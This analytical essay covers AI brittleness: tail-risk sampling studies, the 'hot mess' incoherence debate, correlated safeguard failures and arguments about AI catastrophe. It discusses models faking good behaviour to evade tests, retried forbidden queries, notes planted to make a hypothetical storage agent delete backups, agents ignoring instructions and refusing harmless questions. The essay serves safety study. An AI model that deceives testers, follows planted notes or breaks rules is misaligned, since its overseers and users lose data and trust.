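If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 10,000, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who does 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no violations. If a company then ran it a million times a year, the agent would break the rule about a hundred times.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for such rare failures in five small models with safety training. They used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they took one answer at temperature zero, then 10,000 answers at temperature one. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

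| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks about as safe as Phi-4 on one try, but after 10,000 tries it has given a harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests. The judge's mistakes could inflate the figures for 10,000 tries, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one in most sets of that size. But the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the result for Llama.

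More ordinary variation is also easy to find. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Llama 3.1 8B's responses varied most on requests about copyright, where it may have been unclear whether complying was wrong at all, and hardly varied on requests about self-harm. The judge caused some of the apparent changes, but even at temperature one alone, with only five seeds, 13% to 24% of requests got mixed responses.

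Finding very rare outputs by brute force takes a huge number of samples, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely as in the original. The original's rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about that size. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

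They also found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate rate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting the answer the next customer will get, since that customer will phrase the request differently.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer would like to know the risk over all the queries a model will receive. If query i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output from n queries is

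1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A few unusually risky queries often account for most of this risk, and a small test probably won't include them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how risky those queries will be. The method estimates each test query's probability of causing a failure, rather than recording only whether it caused one. These probabilities can be informative even if every answer in the test was harmless.

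They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of queries. Let p be the highest probability among n queries. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, suggests that −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line with ln n once n is large. Each tenfold increase in n should then divide ln(1/p) by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the odds have gone from one in 10^6 to one in 10^4, so the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000, or one in 460, and about 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, or one in 60. A model with no failures in the test could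 therefore have a query in its first 100,000 that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. The researchers' method fits the line to the ten riskiest test queries rather than to two points, but the extrapolation works the same way.

They tested it on older Claude models with automatically written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. To save money, most of the tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, rather than the probability that the model would reveal the recipe in any wording.

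A factor of ten is a wide margin, but when nothing goes wrong in the test, a rough estimate is much better than none. The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes future queries, though more numerous, will come from the same population as the test queries, but attackers will change their queries when the first ones fail.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Random failures may also seem reassuring, because an AI that errs differently each time doesn't sound like one pursuing a secret plan. In a post on the "hot mess" theory, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently, pointing out that humans are intelligent and often incoherent. In an accompanying survey, separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as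 less coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that included Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure this in AI systems. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Suppose the storage agent should free exactly two terabytes. If it frees 1.5 every time, its average squared error is 0.25, all from bias. If it frees 1.5 in half its runs and 2.5 in the other half, the error is still 0.25, but all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

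The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how a model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. In the science and general-knowledge tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from run to run, so some of the variance came from the input.

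The clearest finding was that longer reasoning went with more incoherent errors. This held for every model and every kind of task, whether the researchers measured length in reasoning tokens or in actions. Harder questions take longer and could also cause more erratic mistakes, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

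The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent.

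Averaging ten answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about a tenth, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. But averaging isn't possible for actions that can't be undone.

In their blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about developers training models on the wrong goal, because that produces a consistent error.

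### What the measure leaves out

RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence is "uninteresting" and that the study shifts between it and the ordinary meaning. An incoherent agent in the ordinary sense can't carry out a plan, but an extremely competent agent can be highly incoherent in the study's sense as long as its few remaining errors are random.

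For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.01 and 0.03. Incoherence rises from 25% to 75%, although the larger model has a tenth of the total error and a lower variance. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

Incoherence is especially uninformative about rules that an agent either keeps or breaks. If the storage agent deletes a backup with probability q, and we score a deletion as 1 and no deletion as 0, the average squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an incoherence of 1 − q. An agent that deletes a backup in one run out of a thousand scores 99.9%, whether it deleted the backup by mistake or to sabotage the company.

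Bias isn't evidence of a bad goal. The CoinRun agent that kept running to the wall was biased because of what it had learned to pursue, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may not know chemistry. When bias falls as models grow, the larger models may simply know more.

Another critic questioned whether longer reasoning causes the incoherence. Some answers may take longer to argue for than others. If a short argument can support only one plausible wrong answer to a question but a long one can support several, errors will vary more among the longer runs because of the question, regardless of the model. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

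The study's results also give reason to doubt that longer reasoning itself makes errors more erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself. So an unusually long run is a useful warning that another run may give a different answer, but there's little reason to think that cutting the reasoning short would help.

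Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that the measure deliberately excludes the error rate because it is meant to show what failures look like when they happen. Developers already work hard to reduce total error, but they aren't trying to change how much of it comes from variance. Even with a very capable model, Sohl-Dickstein would much prefer the remaining errors to be mostly variance, because a goal that the model wasn't trained to pursue would then be less likely to persist over time or be shared between copies. Sohl-Dickstein admitted that the blog post had been hasty and partly sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only errors. Sohl-Dickstein still considered the link with length extremely robust but called the relationship with model size complex.

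The point about copies is good because a thousand copies that each go wrong in a different way would struggle to cooperate on a plan. The point about persistence is weaker. The measure compares the results of separate runs, so it can't show whether a run that adopts a bad goal at step 10 still has it at step 500.

The two also disagreed about deception. RobertM thought a system that was only pretending to be friendly could look incoherent but harmless in tests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system's errors would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That's true when the system acts on its goal, but if it behaves well in a test to avoid detection, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

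### Keeping the best run and paying for the worst

The same random draws affect capability and safety. They decide whether the storage agent finds the large files and whether it touches the backups, so in that respect the symmetry claim is right. The difference lies in what people can do with the results. Suppose that in each run the agent has a 50% chance of freeing the space and a 99.9% chance of keeping the backups safe:

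| Runs | At least one run frees the space | Every run keeps the backups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |

A mediocre agent can perform like an excellent one if it is run ten times and someone can recognise a good result and discard the others. But if all ten runs work on the company's real disks and one deletes a backup, discarding that run's result won't restore the backup.

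Randomness also helps people who want to misuse a model, because they can ask the same forbidden question repeatedly and keep the one harmful reply, as Angell and colleagues in effect did. Jones and colleagues point out that repeated attempts will eventually succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. This advantage is smaller if the company watches for repeated requests, or if the attacker is a novice who may not be able to tell a correct recipe from a wrong one.

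Lowering the temperature makes rare harmful answers rarer. It also makes a model's attempts at a problem more alike, so ten runs are less likely to include one that solves a difficult problem. A developer might therefore choose a high temperature for a mathematical search with a proof checker and a low one for an agent with access to backups. A low temperature won't help when the harmful answer is the most likely one.

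Capability doesn't always depend on only the best run. A customer-service agent that calculates refunds has to get each one right the first time, so its task success, like its safety, depends on every run. The best run is enough only when someone can discard the bad ones before they have any effect, which is usually easier with a wrong answer than with a harmful action.

Checking for harm can restore the balance if the check comes before the agent's changes take effect. The company could let the agent work on a copy of the disks, confirm that the backups are still there, and only then apply the changes to the real disks. If the agent breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs and the check misses 1% of violations, a violation gets through once in a million runs. The chance that at least one gets through in 10,000 runs falls from 63% to 1%.

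That calculation assumes that the check is equally good at catching every kind of violation. Suppose it misses 1% of violations because it never detects one unusual kind. If all of the agent's violations are of that kind, the check catches none of them. Some harms are also much harder to detect than a missing backup. In the file-server cases described earlier, the checkers that were given only the proposed action missed every trap.

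The company could also run the agent three times from the same starting point and delete a file only if all three runs propose it. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proposing to delete a particular backup, all three will propose it one time in a billion. However, the agent will also delete fewer of the files it should. And if a disguised link leads every run to the same mistake, requiring all three to agree won't prevent it.

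A failed safety check should stop the job and alert a person, even though a failed attempt at the task itself may only call for another try. With code, the natural response to a failed check is to rerun the agent until something passes, which is fairly safe when violations are rare. But suppose an unusual set-up makes the agent break the rule in 99% of its runs, while the check still misses 1% of violations and approves all harmless work. If the software stops at the first rejection, a violation gets through about 1% of the time. If it keeps trying until a run passes, about half of the runs it accepts will be violations, because harmless runs are now about as rare as violations that the check misses.

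## How to tell the four kinds apart, and how one turns into another

A deleted backup looks the same whether the cause was a saboteur, an odd folder, a mistake eighty steps earlier or an unlucky draw. To find the cause, a tester has to change one condition and hold the others still. Each kind of brittleness has its own test:

- For sampling variation, rerun the identical input many times.
- For distribution shift, draw ordinary inputs at random from the new setting.
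- For adversarial fragility, search for the worst input and record how much effort the search took.
- For error compounding, lengthen the task while keeping each step equally hard.

The reruns come first because the other tests depend on them. A tester who doesn't know how much results vary from an identical start can't tell whether a new disk caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway.

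### Testing the storage agent

Suppose a tester runs all four tests on the storage agent and records task success and rule-keeping. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Runs that free the space | Runs that keep the backups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar jobs, ten identical runs of each | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 jobs drawn at random from the company's own disks, ten runs of each | 88% | 95% |
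| One familiar job with the worst of 500 planted notes, 100 runs | 90% | 20% |
| Ten familiar jobs in a row as a single task, 200 runs | 35% | 90% |

In 85 of the familiar jobs, the agent freed the space all ten times, and in five it never did. The other ten jobs had mixed results, so only those would benefit from another try. The agent lost a backup once in the 1,000 runs, on a job whose other nine runs went well, which suggests the loss happened by chance. With only one loss, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180.

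On the company's own disks, the small drop in task success could easily be due to which 100 jobs the tester happened to draw. The drop in rule-keeping has a clear cause. All 50 losses came from five disks that each had a folder linking to the backup drive, and the agent lost the backups on those disks every time. Rerunning the agent wouldn't help, but training it on linked folders might.

The worst note reduced backup survival to 20% without affecting task success. That figure comes only from 100 runs the tester did after finding the note. The reruns were needed because the agent loses a backup about once in 1,000 runs anyway. If the tester tried 500 harmless notes once each, there would be a 39% chance of seeing at least one loss and blaming the note.

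The long task succeeded about 35% of the time, as simple multiplication predicts (0.9¹⁰). The backups survived only 90% of the long runs, when they should have survived 99%, or about 95% at the highest plausible loss rate. Of the 20 losses, 18 came during the last two jobs. When the tester gave those two jobs to fresh agents, with the disks in the same state, losses were as rare as usual, so the problem was the agent's long history and not the jobs themselves. The software had summarised the older text and dropped the sentence about backups. Restating it before each job would probably fix this.

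Only length reduced the agent's capability by much, while a planted note, a linked folder and a long history each seriously reduced its safety. Results from the familiar jobs alone would have suggested that the agent was weaker in capability than in safety.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues separated some of these kinds in real agents. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because those contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Their twelve measures have four headings:

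| Heading | What the measures cover | Kind of brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Differences in outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost across five runs of one task | Sampling variation |
| Robustness (three) | Loss of accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction | Distribution shift |
| Predictability (three) | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success | None directly |
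| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | None directly |

The predictability measures show whether an agent can warn people that it has probably failed, whatever the cause. The safety measures concern what fails rather than why it fails.

Even the measures that match a kind of brittleness cover only part of it. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, so they warn that agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The shifts they tested were mild, and none involved a kind of disk the agent had never seen. Most models coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, but differed more in how they handled an instruction with typos and abbreviations.

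Rabanser and colleagues leave out attacks and don't measure error compounding, and they list both as future work. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, but the higher levels need both more steps and more complex reasoning, so a lower score there couldn't be attributed to the number of steps.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy varies far more between models than reliability does. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Consistent failure counts as consistency, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. An agent that succeeds on about half the tasks scores only 0.55. These scores use a corrected formula. An earlier version gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36.

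The most accurate agent kept all the rules on 99% of tasks, compared with 67% for the least accurate. The measures of accuracy and rule-keeping overlap, because the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that gets better at arithmetic therefore also appears better behaved, so this result supports the symmetry claim less than it seems to.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An agent that wipes the backups in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4% of runs. A company choosing between them needs to see the rate and the severity separately.

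### Right once or right sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues combined several kinds of brittleness in one score. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The strictest measure requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure.

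That drop mixes sampling variation across repeats with a mild distribution shift between variants. The intermediate scores help to separate them:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

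GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost equal, so repeating a question rarely changed whether the model answered it correctly. Its final score is lower because it consistently failed a few questions. GPT-6 Luna's results depended much more on chance. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions with mixed results.

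Failing one variant was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would pass all four in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴), close to its actual 80.5%. Models usually had the skill a family required but failed because of some detail in one variant.

The exam also uses a weak form of adversarial search. Its writers kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it, so the models would presumably do better on easy questions not selected this way. The effect is limited because most of the models in the results came out after the writers had finished. People also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per family) on a single try without tools.

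The exam measures capability, but safety training affected some of the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of its runs. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### How one kind becomes another

Outside a test, nobody holds the other conditions still, and a failure of one kind can lead to another.

An opponent who gets enough tries can turn a rare random output into a dependable one. Suppose a planted note makes the storage agent delete a backup once in 1,000 runs. A tester who tried the note 20 times would probably dismiss it. But if the agent reads the note on 100 disks every night, that makes 3,000 readings in a month, and the chance of at least one deletion is 95%. The saboteur only has to plant the note, because the company's schedule repeats the attempt. If the company could limit the agent to ten readings,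 the chance would be about 1%.

An adversarial input is a distribution shift that someone has chosen by searching. An opponent who controls all of an agent's inputs can make every one of them the worst input, so the average falls to the minimum. If the opponent controls only a share ε of the inputs, the average becomes

(1 − ε) × (ordinary average) + ε × (minimum).

With the invented figures above, adding the worst note to 1% of familiar jobs would lower the backup survival rate from 99.9% to 99.1%, while adding it to every job would lower the rate to 20%.

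An opponent can also learn from an accident which weakness to exploit. Only five company disks in 100 had a link to the backup drive, but a saboteur who learned about the problem could put a link on all of them. The reverse can happen when people share a successful jailbreak online. Others paste it in without searching for one themselves, and it becomes part of the ordinary population of inputs.

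A long run can produce a shift even if nothing outside it changes, because the agent's own actions determine what it reads next. One slip can leave the disks in a state that training didn't include because no competent run would produce it. Models may also make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of putting the agent into such a state, after which it gets everything wrong. In a 100-step task, it will get about five steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only one step. In a 200-step task, the average is about 19. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps, because there are more chances to slip and more steps left to get wrong afterward.

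A developer can limit this damage by training the agent on the odd states that its own slips produce.

### When safeguards fail together

People often add safeguards hoping that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail in the same situations, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

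Even partial overlap in what safeguards miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of violations, half of those misses are violations that no safeguard can detect, and the other half are independent.

| Number of safeguards | All miss, if every miss is independent | All miss, if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
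| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.0% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two checkers. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With miss rates of 10% and 5%, both checkers miss 0.5% of violations if their errors are independent and at most 5% if their errors overlap completely. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 2.1%, about four times the independent figure. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about that size when pairs of models gave yes-or-no verdicts on the same claims.

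Using checkers from different model families helped surprisingly little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because a lower correlation reduces only the second term of the formula, while a checker that makes more mistakes increases the first.

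Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one question, but all nine were wrong on 51. Kohli calculated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and that adding more judges like these could never raise this above about 2.6. Some of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included questions on which they disagreed.

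Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk for a group. Imagine four equally common types of violation and three checkers. Each checker misses one type that the other two catch, and all three miss the fourth type. Each checker then misses half of all violations, and any two jointly miss a quarter, exactly as if they were independent. But all three also jointly miss a quarter, when independent checkers would jointly miss only an eighth. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap for 67 models that attempted the same maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

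Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing two checkers with better ones should still reduce misses, but a larger share of the remaining misses may be common to both.

The same question applies to the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They found almost all the same weaknesses in three relatively cheap techniques: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers. Combining these three would therefore add less protection than their number suggests.

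Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way, which is a form of distribution shift. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies may not want to build it. They found it more practical to combine debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, although both could fail through dangerous generalisation.

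These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A shared weakness means that two techniques could fail under the same condition, not that they usually would. Some of the judgements are inconsistent. For a technique in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, Dung and Mai allow for deception and collusion in their discussion but rule out both in their summary table.

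Extra safeguards help most against sampling variation, because an unlucky draw in one doesn't make an unlucky draw in another more likely. They help less against an unfamiliar situation, which every safeguard faces at once, or against an opponent, who can search for an input that gets past all of them. For the storage company, a third AI checker is probably worth less than a safeguard that fails for different reasons. If the company gives the agent read-only access to the backup drive, the agent can't delete the backups even if a note or a disguised link fools it. Someone could set the permissions wrongly, but whatever fools the agent wouldn't make that mistake more likely.

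## Which kind of brittleness each argument about AI risk needs

People use brittleness to argue for at least four conclusions: that AI is too unreliable to cause a catastrophe, that it is too unreliable to keep safe, that reliability and safety will improve together, and that ability will become robust while safety stays fragile. Most of the writers discussed below accept only part of one of these arguments, and several have made claims that count against the rest of it. To test an argument, we can identify the kind of brittleness its premises need and check whether the conclusion follows when "brittleness" means only that kind throughout.

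### Too unreliable to be dangerous

The most reassuring of the four arguments runs like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI agent would have to get a long series of actions right.
2. AI agents usually go wrong somewhere in a long series of actions.
3. So AI agents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

This argument needs error compounding. Bengio and colleagues came close to it in February 2026, though only for the agents of that time.

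A narrower version appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They discuss agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period, such as a boat-racing program that circled forever to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. This prediction covers only one way of training agents, and most of their case against catastrophe doesn't depend on agents being clumsy. They argue that organisations try out a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, so a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail early and never get the major jobs. This only works if distribution shift is mild, because good conduct in minor jobs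 has to carry over to major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a system might fake good conduct until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

They don't think AI will stay weak, either. Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" in a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, and limited the essay's framework to a world without a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

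In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace listed many possible holes in the argument for catastrophic risk, and two of them resemble this one. Grace first described "weak pseudo-agents", systems that bring about some result through a huge collection of reflexes. Such a system might tidy a house well but wouldn't find strange new ways to tidy it or pursue tidiness reliably in novel circumstances. This is a claim about distribution shift. Grace also imagined a future in which schemes can become only slightly more complicated than today's "before the world's uncertainties overwhelm planning". That is closer to a claim about long tasks, but the obstacle is the world's unpredictability, which would limit even a flawless planner. Grace presented both as gaps that someone might be able to fill, and concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though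 not overwhelmingly likely.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for the second premise. They and their colleagues gave leading agents the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had also spent less than half of their budget for calls to AI models. Two attempts is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a plan to overpower humanity would be at least as open-ended as a research paper and, like a research paper, would have no automatic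 check.

Error compounding alone gives a reason to think that agents can't carry out long plans yet, which is a weaker conclusion than the one the argument states. A time horizon of one working week that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working year in about 20 months. Agents will probably take longer to reach that horizon on messy tasks than on METR's tidy ones, but nobody has shown that they will take decades longer.

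The first premise is also false for some catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes an enormous loss of data, which might take only one bad command. They think the bigger problem in that case is that so much power is in one place. And a person who uses AI to do harm can correct the agent's mistakes, so the agent doesn't need to complete the whole series alone.

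The argument still fails if it relies on distribution shift instead of error compounding. No AI has ever taken over a country, so the situation would be unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity alone is no reason to expect failure. An agent can keep its abilities in an unfamiliar situation, as the CoinRun agent did when it still dodged enemies after the coin had moved.

### Too unreliable to trust

The alarming argument starts from similar facts:

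1. A safeguard has to work in every situation that an AI system meets.
2. Today's safeguards work in most situations.
3. One failure could be catastrophic.
4. So a catastrophe will happen sooner or later.

The online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that society will come to rely on AI for medicine, electricity, news and much else, and will therefore put it in every possible situation: "If your technique mostly works, it will surely fail." One of its examples is the potato in Ireland, which seemed an ideal crop until blight struck after people had come to depend on it. The essay adds that even a perfect record isn't enough, because the situations seen so far are a tiny part of those to come. This argument needs distribution shift, because nobody in it is attacking the system and one step is enough for a failure.

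Whether a safeguard will "surely" fail depends on how its failure rate changes. If the chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. If the rate starts at 1% and developers halve it each year, the total chance never exceeds 2%, however long people use AI. The argument that the safeguard will surely fail therefore also needs the premise that the rate will stop falling or that new uses will push it up as fast as developers bring it down.

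Commercial aviation gives some idea of how hard it is to keep a failure rate falling. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that fatalities per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. AI developers won't have 50 years. People can also judge an airliner's safety largely by whether it lands safely, while an AI system can go wrong in far more ways.

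A commenter on the essay about reliability questioned whether the failure of safeguards would lead to catastrophe. Some nuclear reactors have a floor designed for the failure of every cooling system. It channels the molten fuel into separate portions, each too small to keep the reaction going. The commenter wanted an equivalent for AI, such as a record of every large computing centre and a plan to disconnect any of them. Someone who accepts that safeguards will fail can still reject the conclusion that catastrophe will follow, if a simple backup like this would limit the damage.

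Narayanan and Kapoor also think a major safeguard is bound to fail, but they draw a calmer conclusion. They call training models to refuse misuse "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix it. They therefore want most protection to come from outside the model, through email filters, better-secured software and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

Their explanation for the brittleness differs somewhat from adversarial fragility. In their example, a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email and uses it to steal passwords. A marketing department might make the same request, so the model isn't making a mistake when it writes the email. The AI Security Institute's tests showed that models can get much better at refusing plainly dangerous requests, but that is no reason to expect them to spot the criminal's request. A company might do better by looking at everything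 the same customer has asked for, which is one reason Barak considers detection more important than refusal.

An AI that breaks the rules of its assignment may still respect a ban on entering someone else's computer. People sometimes miss this distinction and reach the alarming conclusion more directly, by arguing that an AI that can't do its job reliably surely can't follow its rules reliably. The research experiment seems to support this argument, since the agents that wrote the rejected papers also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. But a page limit is part of the assignment, so an agent that exceeds it has failed at the task as well as broken a rule, which is little evidence of whether it would respect the ban.

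### Two engineers, one word

Suppose two engineers at the storage company are arguing about whether to give their agent more access. The skeptic says the agent is much too brittle to steal the company's data. Copying the backups to an outside server unnoticed would take about 200 steps, and the agent gets only 98% of steps right. Her more worried colleague agrees that the agent is brittle, but says this is why it shouldn't have access to the backups, since it will break as soon as it meets an unusual disk. She replies that an agent that breaks whenever something is unusual could hardly manage a theft. He says she has just admitted that its safety training will break too.

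By this point, the skeptic and her colleague are each using the other's admission to prove something it doesn't support. Their claims are about different kinds of brittleness, and both can be true of the same agent. The skeptic began with error compounding. If the agent can't repair its mistakes, its chance of completing the theft is 0.98²⁰⁰, or a little under 2%. Her colleague meant distribution shift. If five of the next hundred disks have a disguised link to the backup drive, the agent will wipe five sets of backups, each with a single command.

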